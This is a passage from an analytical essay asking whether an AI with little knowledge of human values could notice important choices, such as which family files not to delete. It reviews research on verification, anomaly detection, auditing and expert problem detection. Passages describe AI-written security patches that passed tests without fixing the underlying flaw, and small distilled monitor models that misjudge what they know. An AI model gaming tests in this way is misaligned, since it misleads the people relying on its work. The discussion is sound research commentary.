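In the main part of the study, Pandit and colleagues tested 29 models as graders and measured balanced accuracy, the average of how often a grader approves right steps and how often it catches wrong ones. Random guessing gets 50%. GPT-5 did best, with 86.5%. GPT-4.1, an older model, got 56.2%, and its published scores imply that it approved about 98% of the right steps but caught only about 14% of the wrong ones. The other weak graders also approved nearly everything, so they raised hardly any false alarms but missed most of the wrong steps.

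In one of the mistakes that got through, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a proof that covered one case and left out another. Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, approved the step, but the human graders noticed the missing case. Noticing an omission like this requires some idea of what should be there. A clean-up report has a similar gap if it lists every deletion accurately but doesn't mention whose voice was on one of the recordings.

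Careful checking also took a lot of computation. When the researchers let gpt-oss-120B reason for longer, a score that combines the two rates rose from 61.5 to 74.6. Taking a majority vote among as many as 16 quick judgments from a smaller model barely helped. The ranking of the graders roughly followed how well they solve hard problems themselves, and Pandit and colleagues suggest that some minimum of solving ability may be necessary for checking. This is compatible with their optimism about weaker checkers, because a checker could be less capable than the solver and still need to be fairly capable.

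These models are more than a year old, and newer ones would no doubt score higher on competition problems. But those scores would still come from a test in which the model is given a solution and asked to look for mistakes.

### Recognizing a fact

The best evidence that judging needs less *information* comes from a study of memory. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) made up 150 facts, for example that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open language models on ten paraphrases of each fact and tested the models during training. Some questions asked for the answer ("What is the cure?"), and others asked the model to confirm or reject a suggested one ("Is Hoibalbali the cure?").

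All the models learned to judge suggested answers before they could produce the answers themselves. When the researchers then trained them on unrelated facts, their ability to produce answers collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly and leveled off at a higher point. Similarly, many people can't recall a former neighbor's name but would recognize it at once.

Davidson and colleagues found the same pattern in commercial models, using facts that vary in how much has been written about them. Asked for the scores of NBA basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right half the time. When the researchers suggested a score, it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about a game and Alice is right. If the model judges their answers separately, at those rates, it accepts only Alice's answer about 70% of the time and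 only Bob's about 2% of the time. Otherwise it accepts both or neither.

Part of that gap comes from the format, because random guessing gets half of yes-or-no questions right but almost no basketball scores. Davidson and colleagues allow for this by comparing a model with one that always gives the more common answer. If only one suggestion in ten is wrong, a model that accepts everything is right 90% of the time. A model with GPT 5.4's rates would be right about 81% of the time, which is worse than accepting everything. This baseline is even harder to beat when the important cases are rarer. If one file in 40,000 is precious, an assistant that never asks about any file is right 99.9975% of the time.

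Still, this does support the claim. The models could recognize facts that they had seen too rarely to recall, so recognizing took less information than recalling. But it still took some, and with too little exposure the models could do neither, which is roughly what happened with old lottery numbers. GPT 5.4 has read about the NBA, but it has read about this family's grandmother only if the family wrote something down where the assistant can see it.

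Two other results are less encouraging for anyone who wants an AI to notice things. The first concerns facts that change. When the researchers retrained the models with a new answer to each question, the models soon produced only the new one. But when asked to judge, they accepted both answers, since nothing in the training data showed that the old one was now false. Much of what matters to people changes in the same way. A year ago the grandmother's messages were routine, and deleting them was fine. Then she died, and nobody updated the drive to show that the old rule no longer applied. An assistant that remembers both facts about her messages and accepts whichever one somebody suggests would probably approve the deletion.

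The other result concerns small models, which companies might want to use as cheap, constant monitors. Developers often make them by *distillation*, training a small model on the outputs of a large one. Davidson and colleagues found that distillation preserved a model's ability to accept true statements better than its ability to reject false ones. When the researchers asked the smallest version of GPT 5.4 for an obscure fact, it often declined to answer, which is sensible for a model that doesn't know. It was less cautious when they asked it to judge a suggested answer. A monitor like this could fail to recognize the limits of its knowledge when judging an action, even if it recognizes them when asked to act.

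Davidson and colleagues distinguish gaps in factual knowledge from gaps in computation, such as the one between checking a Hamiltonian cycle and finding one, and from aesthetic gaps, such as when people recognize great writing but can't produce it or even explain what makes it great. Judgments about what matters to somebody are probably closest to the aesthetic kind, which is also the hardest to measure because there is no answer key to grade against.

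### Mistakes that models can fix but not find

Some earlier studies found that noticing a mistake was the hard part, the opposite of what the claim predicts. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions to simple tasks such as putting words in alphabetical order. They asked five language models to name the first wrong step or report that there was none. GPT-4, the best of them, was right 52.9% of the time. The mistakes were easy to see. In one solution, a word disappeared from the list halfway through. Human annotators with no special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where the errors were.

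The researchers then told the model PaLM 2 where the first mistake was and had it redo the solution from there. This corrected between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task. Redoing the solution from a random step corrected only 5% to 22%, so knowing the location helped a lot. PaLM 2 located mistakes in at most about a quarter of cases. Tyen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is finding mistakes rather than correcting them.

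Calling the second task "fixing" somewhat exaggerates the contrast. Telling a model that step 4 is the first mistake also tells it that steps 1 to 3 are right and that its first idea for step 4 was wrong. Whoever points out the mistake has already solved much of the problem, as has the father who asks about Grandma's last voicemail.

Giving a model the correct solution doesn't ensure that it can find the error either. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, gave models incorrect solutions to math problems and asked for the first wrong step. They then repeated the test with a correct solution included for comparison.

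| | Random guess | Without the correct solution | With the correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, grade-school problems | 18.3% | 54.5% | 63.6% |
| GPT-4o, harder problems | 9.5% | 39.3% | 43.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, grade-school problems | 18.3% | 49.9% | 62.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, harder problems | 9.5% | 24.1% | 39.5% |

Llama 3.1 405B can solve about 97% of grade-school problems like these, but it missed more than a third of the mistakes even when given a correct solution. Across the models, whether a model could solve a problem was only weakly related to whether it could find the mistake in someone else's attempt.

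One difficulty was that a correct solution may take a different route from the incorrect one, so their steps don't line up. Most models did better when they first rewrote the correct solution to follow the original attempt. But Qwen2.5-72B-Math, which specializes in solving math problems, did worse. It often copied the mistake into its rewrite, then invented steps to reach the right answer. It could solve the same step correctly when given the problem alone, so a model like this has the knowledge it needs to detect the mistake but doesn't apply it.

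These tests are harder than detection in one way and easier in another. They are harder because the model must find the exact location of the mistake, whereas an assistant only needs to flag a folder as possibly important, even if it can't say which file is the problem. They are easier because Srivatsa and colleagues used only solutions that contained a mistake and told the models to look for one, a hint that the assistant on the shared drive doesn't get.

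Models were also weak at finding mistakes partly because of their training. Developers had put enormous effort into getting them to produce answers, and less into getting them to find faults. Tyen and colleagues trained a much smaller model to find mistakes on four of their five tasks and tested it on the fifth, leaving out each task in turn. It beat the large model on four of the five, though it was still not accurate enough to be of much use. So the early results don't show that finding mistakes is inherently harder than producing answers.

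Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the security flaws in an academic test at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Repairing such flaws can now be harder than finding them. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to repair six serious, complicated flaws that people had already identified. The models seldom succeeded. They often closed only some of the routes an attacker could use, or added code that passed the tests without fixing the underlying cause. The researchers, who work for the security company 1Password, deliberately chose difficult flaws, so the results don't show how well models repair ordinary ones. But the results reverse the pattern from 2023, because these models knew what was wrong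 and still usually couldn't fix it.

### Thousands of reports and few repairs

The gap between finding and fixing looks even larger outside the laboratory. In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, started Project Glasswing, which uses AI to look for security flaws in important software. Anthropic reports many of these flaws to the maintainers of open-source programs and keeps a public ledger. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, an Infosecurity Magazine article (Poireault, 2026), 217 flaws had been marked as fixed by early November, and 4,866 more had been reported to maintainers.

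The two numbers don't measure difficulty, so they don't show that noticing a problem is more than twenty times easier than solving it. The ledger undercounts repairs. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared it with Anthropic's dashboard, which lists 629 flaws that maintainers have fixed, whether or not they replied to the report. That is still about one in eight of those reported. Many of the reports were also recent. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security company's analysis on which Poireault's article draws, more than 4,600 of the ledger's 7,349 entries had appeared since early September.

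The main shortage seems to be of people who can check the reports. By October, Anthropic had more than 29,000 possible flaws and had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. It describes itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". Between finding a flaw and fixing it, people have to decide whether it is real. Each check may be fairly easy, but doing 29,000 of them is hard.

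Some projects agreed to receive reports that nobody had reviewed, which leaves the reviewing to their maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, examined 34 reports from Anthropic. Poireault reports that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. Anthropic says 94.2% of findings are genuine, but KIberblick points out that this figure covers only the findings that outside security firms have reviewed, about 17% of the total, and includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decide not to fix. In late October, curl stopped accepting private reports of low and medium severity because it was getting so many reports from all sources.

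KIberblick also uses AI to search for flaws, but on a much smaller scale. It checks each finding and adds a reproducible demonstration before reporting it to a maintainer. Of its 120 findings, 80% have been fixed. KIberblick has an interest in making its method look good, and it may have chosen easier projects. Still, if careful checking can raise the share of repairs that much, a low share mostly reflects too many unchecked reports.

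Maintainers and models also disagree about how severe flaws are. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Whether a program contains a flaw is largely a technical question, but the flaw's severity depends on what people use the program for and what they would lose, which the maintainers usually know more about. An assistant has to make a similar judgment about what matters to people when it decides which files to ask about.

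Some of the delay probably also occurs because repairs are hard to write. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) promises to include a repair with each report where possible and notes that models can now help develop them. But if many AI-written repairs are incomplete, as Mierczuk and colleagues found, a maintainer has to check the repair as well as the report.

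None of these figures count the flaws that AI didn't find. Comparing independent searches gives a rough estimate of how many there are. Suppose one search finds 100 flaws and a second, independent search finds 50, of which 25 are also on the first list. The first search seems to catch about half of the flaws, so there are probably around 200 in total. Anthropic reports that different models increasingly find the same flaws, which might mean that few are left. It might also mean that the models find the same kinds of flaws and miss the same others, in which case the estimate would be far too low.

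### Does judging take the same skill as doing?

*Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), by the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning, gives a reason to expect that judging is no easier than doing. It argues that in many areas, doing a task well takes the same skill as telling whether someone has done it well. For example, you need to know the rules of grammar both to write grammatical sentences and to spot ungrammatical ones. People who lack the skill would then make more mistakes and also fail to notice them. If this held for AI and human values, an assistant that knew too little to resolve a question of value would also know too little to detect one.

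Kruger and Dunning tested students on humor, logic and grammar, and asked them to estimate how they had done compared with others. Students in the bottom quarter scored around the 12th percentile on average, but put themselves around the 62nd. Those in the top quarter slightly underestimated their standing.

Critics soon pointed out that this pattern can appear even if poor performers have no special lack of insight. Most people consider themselves a bit above average, so suppose everyone guessed the 65th percentile, whatever their score. The bottom quarter, who average about the 12th percentile, would overestimate themselves by about 53 points, and the top quarter, who average about the 88th, would underestimate themselves by about 23. The graph would look much like Kruger and Dunning's, although the best students in this group would have no more insight than the worst. Luck adds to the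 effect, because some people land in the bottom quarter after a bad day and seem overconfident if they judge themselves by their usual performance.

Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, looked for evidence to distinguish the two explanations. If people with low ability really are worse at judging themselves, their estimates should be more scattered around the overall trend than other people's. The researchers found no such difference among 929 people who estimated their own intelligence and took a test. But Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths (2021) tested several thousand people on grammar and logic, using a statistical model that allowed for these effects, and concluded that poor performers are somewhat worse at telling whether their answers are right. Kruger and Dunning had also asked students to grade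 other people's grammar tests, which avoids the problem with self-estimates, and the weakest students graded less accurately.

The evidence from AI fits a modest version of the claim. Pandit and colleagues found that better solvers tend to be better checkers. But a model can have one ability almost entirely without the other. The model that recognized Hamiltonian cycles couldn't produce any, and the math specialist that solved problems couldn't find mistakes. The person who can't cook can tell immediately that a soup is bad by tasting it, which takes no knowledge of cooking, but someone who doesn't know the rules of grammar has no similar way to recognize an error.

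Kruger and Dunning mention an exception that matters for an AI that is supposed to ask. A person has to know enough for some answer to seem right before they can be overconfident, and most people know they can't translate a Slovenian proverb or rebuild a car engine. An assistant that finds a file in an unfamiliar format is in the same position, and might well ask. But it has already handled a hundred ordinary recordings, so when it reaches the voicemail, it may not ask because it already has an answer that seems right.

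## Is noticing that something is wrong easier than saying what it is?

Suppose a pharmacy's vaccine fridge has two thermometers, one reading 4°C and the other 9°C. They can't both be right, so the pharmacist knows at once that something is wrong. But she can't tell which thermometer is faulty, so she doesn't know whether the vaccines have spoiled. A third thermometer that reads 4°C would show that the 9°C reading is wrong, as long as no more than one of the three is broken.

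Engineers call noticing the disagreement *fault detection* and working out which thermometer is broken *fault isolation*. More generally, *anomaly detection* means noticing a departure from what is normal, and *diagnosis* means identifying its cause. The pharmacist can phone for help as soon as two thermometers disagree, before she knows what to do about the vaccines. If an AI could detect questions of value in the same way, it would have little need to understand them.

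### Residuals and signatures

Engineers usually detect faults by comparing a machine's sensors with a model that predicts what the sensors should show. The difference is called a *residual*. In the notation of *Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals* (2019), it is

r = y − ŷ

where y is the reading and ŷ is the prediction. The residual stays close to zero while everything works, and an alarm goes off when it passes some threshold. For the fridge, the model is simply that all the thermometers should agree, so the residuals are the differences between pairs of readings. With three thermometers, A, B and C, each possible fault disturbs a different set of residuals:

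| Broken thermometer | A − B | B − C | A − C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | not zero | zero | not zero |
| B | not zero | not zero | zero |
| C | zero | not zero | not zero |

Each row is a *fault signature*. Engineers isolate a fault by comparing the pattern they observe with the list of signatures, as *Fault detection and diagnosis* (2019) explains. If the fridge has only A and B, the only residual is A − B, which is nonzero whichever one breaks. The two faults have the same signature, so the pharmacist can detect a fault but can't tell which of the two it is.

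The same arithmetic applies to bigger machines. If each residual is either zero or not, n residuals can produce at most 2^n − 1 alarm patterns, because all zeros means nothing is wrong. One residual may be enough to detect ten faults, if all ten disturb it. Telling the ten apart takes at least four residuals, since three allow only seven patterns. The *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2017) also points out that engineers can check whether a fault is detectable by looking at that fault alone, but whether they can isolate it depends on all the others. If a newly discovered fault produces the same pattern as a known one, the alarm still works, but engineers can no longer tell from that pattern which of the two faults occurred.

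A GPS receiver needs signals from at least four satellites to work out its position. According to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995), a fifth satellite may reveal that the position is badly wrong, but identifying the faulty signal takes a sixth. Detection and identification also depend on where the satellites are in the sky. The analysis covered planes approaching six American cities when 21 satellites were working and the military was deliberately degrading the civilian signal. Detection was available 70.7% of the time and identification only 38.3%. With an altimeter and an accurate clock, the figures rose to 96.1% and 94.3%, so the gap nearly disappeared once the receiver had enough information.

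The requirements for detection had the same two parts as the claim about AI. The receiver had to catch at least 99.9% of dangerous position errors, and it could raise no more than one alarm every 500 hours. A plane that used GPS only as a supplement didn't need identification, because the pilot could switch to the main navigation system when the alarm went off. A plane that relied on GPS alone needed both detection and identification. The assistant on the family's shared drive is like the first plane, since it can hand the decision to the family.

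Of the three analogies, this one best supports the claim. Detection needs one model of normal behavior, while diagnosis needs a distinct signature for each fault. Detection therefore takes less information, which is the sense of "easier" that matters most here. It can also catch faults that nobody has thought of, provided they disturb a residual. It can't be harder than diagnosis, because anyone who can name the fault has already noticed that there is one.

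The method depends on conditions that engineers can usually meet. They need a good model of normal behavior, which simple physics provides for the fridge or a GPS receiver. The fault also has to show up in a residual. If both thermometers come from a bad batch and read five degrees too low, they agree with each other and the vaccines spoil without an alarm. Finally, engineers can usually assume that a departure from normal is bad, because they designed the machine to behave normally.

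Nobody designed the family's drive, and its files don't follow an equation. If the assistant deletes the grandmother's voicemail, every number it could check (free space, error messages, programs that still run) will look normal.

### Learning what is normal

Where no equations exist, a program can try to learn what is normal from unlabeled examples. It estimates p(x), roughly how likely an item like x is to appear in a large set of ordinary data, and flags any new item for which p(x) is low. This seems ideal for an AI that knows little about values, because nobody has to tell it what a problem looks like or why anyone would care.

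*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) showed that using a model's likelihood scores to detect unfamiliar images could fail badly on what looked like an easy test. The researchers trained a model on small photographs of things like dogs, trucks and horses, then gave it photographs of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, which is roughly how much storage the model would need for each of the numbers that make up an image, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. New photographs of animals and vehicles averaged 3.46 and house numbers averaged 2.39, so the model gave the unfamiliar images the higher likelihood.

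So the model rated house numbers as more normal than the kind of picture it had trained on. Over the 3,072 numbers that make up each image, the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits, so the model gave a typical house number about 2^3300 times the likelihood of a typical new photograph of that kind. Two other kinds of generative model made the same mistake. But a model trained on house numbers correctly gave animals and vehicles a lower likelihood.

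One explanation is that house numbers are simple pictures. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) reports that these models tend to give lower likelihoods to more complex images, whatever the images show. Another explanation comes from Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 flips is 1,000 heads, yet anyone who saw it would be sure that something was wrong, because nearly every real sequence has around 600 heads. In the same way, an image can have a very high likelihood and still be nothing like the training data. The researchers therefore tested whether the likelihood of new images was close to its usual value, and this caught several of the cases that had fooled the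 earlier method.

*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (K, S and Krishnan, 2026) calls the problem the "likelihood paradox" and lists five kinds of repair that researchers have tried since 2019, including corrections for complexity. Other researchers have stopped using likelihood and use *diffusion models*, which learn to remove noise from images. They add noise to a new image and see how well the model restores it. A model trained on faces should restore faces well and anything else badly.

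Judging recordings by how well the model restores them can also fail. Suppose all the normal recordings on a drive are either very loud or very quiet. When so much noise has been added to a recording that the model can't tell which it was, its best guess is something in between. That guess is poor for every normal recording but excellent for an abnormal one of medium volume. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, prove that this reversal occurs in a simple mathematical version of this situation. Their own detector also measures how strongly the model's internal activity responds to small changes in the input, which can still distinguish normal from abnormal inputs when restoration can't.

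They compared 13 detectors on 12 pairs of image collections, in which a model trained on one collection has to recognize images from another as unfamiliar. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image looks more unusual to the detector than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. These are four of the detectors:

| Detector | Trained on everyday objects, shown celebrity faces | Trained on house numbers, shown celebrity faces | Average over 12 pairs |
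|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood (diffusion model) | 0.484 | 0.636 | 0.584 |
| DiffPath | 0.887 | 0.328 | 0.784 |
| EigenScore | 0.427 | 0.994 | 0.838 |
| DUO | 0.544 | 0.996 | 0.897 |

Detectors have improved since 2018. But DUO, which has the best average, does little better than chance at telling celebrity faces apart from the everyday objects in its training data (CIFAR-100). DiffPath does well on that task but much worse than chance when the familiar images are house numbers. A person would find both tasks trivial, and probably wouldn't expect a program to do well on one and fail at the other.

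### Abnormal in what way?

Better engineering may fix some of these failures, but part of the problem is that "unusual" has no single meaning. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) argues that even a perfect model of the data's probability density, p(x), wouldn't be enough to detect anomalies, because which data points count as unusual depends on how the data is represented.

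Suppose a box holds paper squares whose sides are equally likely to be any length from 0 to 10 cm. If we describe the squares by side length, none is more unusual than any other. If we describe the same squares by area, the small ones are crowded together at the low end of the scale and the large ones are spread thinly, so a square with 9 cm sides has a ninth of the likelihood of one with 1 cm sides. A detector that flags low likelihood would now flag the large squares. The data don't determine which description is right, so whoever sets up the detector has to decide.

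The detector's designers also have to assume something about what anomalies look like. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) notes that such assumptions are critical and that researchers often leave them unstated. A common one is that anomalies are equally likely to appear anywhere. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show that if this is true, flagging whatever has a low likelihood is the best possible method. But it often isn't true. *Deep Active Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2018) gives an example with a tight cluster of points and some others scattered around. Without further information, nobody can tell whether the anomalies are the scattered points or the cluster, which could be forty nearly identical small payments that a thief made with a stolen card.

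Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) show in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a less accurate model of normal data can make a better detector. Suppose familiar readings average 0 and unfamiliar ones average 2, with the same spread. An accurate model of the familiar readings is a bell curve centered on 0. It treats −2 as just as suspicious as 2, so it raises many false alarms on low readings. A model that wrongly puts the center far below 0 does better because it treats higher readings as more suspicious than lower ones. It does better only because whoever chose it knew that the unfamiliar readings would be high.

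They found something similar in real image models. Detection improved by more than ten percentage points on average when they kept only the features that best separated familiar images from a particular unfamiliar collection. But the features that helped with one collection made detection worse for others, so choosing the right features requires knowing in advance what kind of unfamiliar images to look for.

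Li and colleagues also criticize the popular shortcut of taking a program trained for another task and flagging whatever it is unsure about. A program trained only to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane a dog if the airplane has the features the program uses to distinguish dogs from cats. It may also be unsure about an ordinary photograph that contains both a cat and a dog. Similarly, an assistant trained to sort recordings into "keep" and "delete" could be very confident about the voicemail, since nothing in its training required it to learn about callers who have died.

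Detection also has limits in principle. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) cites an earlier proof that, in the most general setting, no method can detect unfamiliar examples without error when they overlap with familiar ones. It also describes a method that can learn to detect them when the two groups are more than a fixed distance apart. The voicemail overlaps with familiar examples in size, format and age.

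Anomaly detectors are still useful to people who know what they want to find. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (2025) observes that experts in a field often decide where normal data end and anomalies begin, and that the boundary depends on the application. *Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs* (2026) found that no method worked best on every kind of log, but that detectors improve when their training data contain no anomalies. Software engineers can supply such data fairly easily, for example from days when they confirm that the system was stable.

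That is an easy way to give a detector information about what people care about, and an assistant's designers could try to copy it by collecting old clean-ups that nobody complained about. But a missing recording is easier to overlook than a crashed server, so some of those clean-ups would have been bad ones.

### A hundred questions for the auditor

Auditors have a problem much like the family's. A company's accounts for a single year can contain hundreds of thousands of postings, nearly all routine, and auditors have time to examine only a few in detail. They can use an anomaly detector to rank the postings by how unusual they are, then work down from the top.

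In *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026) planted five kinds of anomaly in a real client's ledger of about 280,000 postings. They looked at the 100 postings each detector ranked most unusual. Three detectors seemed nearly perfect, with an average of 98 planted anomalies in the top 100. But on average, at least 95.8 of those were of the same kind, postings to an account that nobody had used before. An auditor who worked through the whole list would have learned almost nothing about unusual amounts or odd pairs of accounts.

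To measure this, the researchers allotted each kind of anomaly an equal share of the list and gave no credit for hits beyond that share. With five kinds, a list containing only one kind scores 0.2. The three detectors with 98 hits scored at most 0.226. A simpler detector, which measures how far each posting is from its nearest neighbors, found only about a third as many anomalies, but they were of several kinds, and it scored at least 0.284.

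As with the paper squares, how the researchers described the data mattered. A never-used account stood out when each account had its own column, but when the data recorded only how common each account was, the detectors missed most postings with an unfamiliar account on the other side of the transaction. Anomalies in how entries relate to each other hardly ever appeared in the top 1,000 of any unsupervised detector's list. An assistant could overlook the half-finished novel and its notes in the same way.

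Feedback may not solve this, because a detector can get better at finding the kinds of problem it already finds without finding many new kinds. On a public practice ledger with eight kinds of anomaly, Gronewald and colleagues had a detector learn from the verdict on each posting it submitted for review. The number of real anomalies per hundred reviews rose from 40.0 to 68.3, but the number of different kinds found rose only from 2.7 to 3.0. Similarly, if the family's assistant asks about ten photographs and hears each time that they are precious, it will probably get very good at asking about photographs but not much better at noticing other things the family values.

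The researchers planted the anomalies themselves, and real errors and frauds may be easier or harder to find. Other comparisons had similar results, though. In one they cite, which tested 30 detection methods on 57 datasets, none of the methods that learn without labels was statistically better than the rest. Each did well when its assumptions matched the anomalies in the data.

### Two nurses and a baby

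People often notice problems that no detector would catch, which might seem to support the claim. *Problem Detection* (Klein, Pliske, Crandall and Woods, 2005) examines how they do this. It draws on a review of more than 1,000 incidents that nurses, firefighters, naval officers, weather forecasters and others had described in interviews, and on eight new interviews with wildland firefighters and surgeons. An earlier version of the work (Klein, Pliske et al., 1999) was based on 52 incidents.

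In one incident, an experienced nurse was supervising a new nurse who had nearly finished her training. Walking past an incubator, the experienced nurse noticed that the baby's color was off, his skin was mottled and his belly was slightly rounded. His chart showed an unstable temperature. A small prick on his heel, made several minutes earlier for a blood test, was still bleeding. She asked the trainee how the baby was doing, and the trainee said he seemed "kind of sleepy". The experienced nurse immediately fetched a doctor, who started antibiotics and ordered tests. The baby was developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

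The trainee had seen most of this. She knew that the baby's temperature had fallen over four readings in a row, and she had turned up the heat in the incubator. She thought the baby was just cold, while the experienced nurse saw the readings as part of a pattern of a baby getting sick.

Klein and colleagues use cases like this to argue against a theory that the management researcher David Cowan proposed in 1986. Cowan thought that people notice a problem when small discrepancies between what they see and what they want add up past a threshold. Detection would then work like a simple alarm and be fairly easy. Klein and colleagues reply that the difficult part is recognizing something as a discrepancy in the first place. The trainee took her reading for a minor problem that she had already dealt with, so she had no discrepancies building toward a threshold.

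They also suspect that small discrepancies can have the opposite effect from the one Cowan described. A person who explains away one odd reading after another may become more committed to the original explanation, until undeniable evidence makes them abandon it all at once. Sometimes the sign that something is wrong is that nothing happened, which people notice only if they were expecting something. During the 1991 Gulf War, a naval commander received a report that Iraq had fired a missile toward him. He noticed that none of the other ships nearby was sending messages about it, though they should all have detected it, and correctly concluded that there was no missile.

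In engineering terms, the two nurses had the same readings, y, but different predictions, ŷ. The experienced nurse knew how babies of that age look when they are healthy and when they are getting sick, so she saw a large residual where the trainee saw a small one. Klein and colleagues suggest that in difficult cases, noticing the signs and rethinking the situation may be the same mental act. If so, detection is not always a separate, easier step that comes before diagnosis.

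That may be too strong a reading of this case. The experienced nurse had a good idea of what was happening, but she didn't need to know which bacteria were responsible or which antibiotic would work, and she left those questions to the doctor. Detecting the problem took less knowledge than resolving it, but considerably more than the trainee had near the end of her training. This is evidence against the idea that an AI could notice such problems while knowing very little about them.

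Klein and colleagues describe one incident that, by contrast, fits the claim that noticing a problem is easier than interpreting it. In a naval exercise, a cruiser's crew was expecting a raid by about 40 aircraft when six appeared on radar, some 250 miles away. The commander took them for the front of the main force, sent planes to intercept them, and prepared for the rest to follow. But the six were a decoy, and more than 30 others came in from a different direction. The crew noticed these too late to stop them at a safe distance. They had easily detected the first six planes, but the commander misunderstood what those planes meant.

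The psychologists say that cases like this don't interest them much because they are so straightforward. They deliberately picked incidents with subtle signs, which is reasonable for studying difficult detection but means that their collection can't show how often detection is difficult. They also didn't count how many incidents fell into each category, and they relied on people's memories of events that had often turned out dramatically. The experienced nurse told her story knowing that the baby had sepsis, and nobody interviewed her about the babies who looked a bit off and were fine. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that memories can be distorted and present their conclusions as hypotheses to test. The case of the two nurses clearly shows that detection *can* require expertise, but it can't be used to estimate how often it does.

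Some of their observations are more encouraging for designers of an AI that asks. In half of the incidents from newborn intensive care, the nurses were already looking for trouble, which helped them see what early signs meant. Designers can at least tell an AI to do the same. Earlier research on accidents in power plants and steel mills found that people who arrived late often spotted the problem when the original crew couldn't, because they hadn't spent hours explaining things away. A fresh copy of an AI that hasn't seen the first one's reasoning might help in the same way, though it would still need to know what a problem looks like.

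### Unusual isn't the same as important

An anomaly detector on the shared drive would tell the assistant which files are unusual. The assistant needs to know which ones are important. The two questions have different answers for many files:

| | Important | Unimportant |
|---|---|---|
| **Unusual** | The only copy of a wedding video, by far the longest video on the drive. The detector flags it, correctly. | The 60 GB video cache. The detector flags it, which is a false alarm. |
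| **Ordinary** | The grandmother's last voicemail. The detector passes it, which is a miss. | One of the hundred recordings that the family has already said to delete. The detector passes it, correctly. |

In a well-designed machine, unusual behavior nearly always means that something is wrong, and problems nearly always show up as unusual behavior. A jet engine that starts to vibrate in a new way almost certainly has a problem, and one that behaves exactly as usual is probably fine. This makes fault detection a good case for the claim. In a family's files, though, much of what people treasure is ordinary in every way that a computer easily measures. Letters, snapshots and recordings of someone saying they will be late for dinner are very common, and most of them don't matter.

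Bayes' rule shows what is missing. Li and colleagues use it to explain why knowing how likely an item is among familiar data doesn't reveal whether it came from somewhere else. The same reasoning applies to importance:

P(important | file) = P(file | important) × P(important) / P(file)

An anomaly detector estimates only P(file), the denominator. P(file) is small for a rare kind of file, such as the video cache, which by itself makes the file more likely to be important. But the first term on the right may be just as small, because very few important files look like the video cache either. To estimate that term, the assistant would have to know what important files tend to look like, which is information about what people value.

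Being unusual can still be a useful hint. Suppose eight of the 40,000 files are precious, and the detector flags the 400 strangest, including one of the eight. A flagged file is then 12.5 times as likely to be precious as a file picked at random (1 in 400, compared with 1 in 5,000). That would be an impressive result in most research, but the family would have to answer 400 questions to save one file and would still lose the other seven.

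A better detector could use more properties of each file. With access to the family's email, for example, the assistant might find the funeral arrangements and work out that the voicemail is the last message from someone who has died. But every other file is also unusual in some respect. One is the only recording that begins with a cough, and another is the only spreadsheet saved at 4:13 on a Sunday morning.

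If the detector checks 1,000 unrelated properties and flags the strangest file in every thousand on each, about 37% of files (0.999^1000) will escape every check. The assistant would ask the family about the other 63%, more than 25,000 files. To keep the number of questions reasonable, someone has to tell it that a caller's death matters and a cough doesn't.

Anomaly detection is more promising for noticing when the assistant itself goes wrong. If its weekly clean-up usually removes about 40 files and one week it is about to remove 9,000, a very simple detector can stop it and alert the father. He doesn't have to explain what any of the files mean to him. But the voicemail could easily be among the usual 40 files, in which case the detector would miss it.

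## Can you tell that a choice matters without knowing what people care about?

An anomaly detector can't tell that a caller's death matters and a cough doesn't unless somebody builds that in. The same difficulty may face any method of noticing. As an argument against building an AI that knows little about values and asks, it goes like this:

1. Every choice has countless features, and an AI can flag only a few of them.
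2. A feature deserves a flag only if it bears on something that somebody cares about.
3. So an AI that reliably flags the right features must already know what people care about.
4. The plan was to build an AI that doesn't know what people care about.
5. So the plan can't work.

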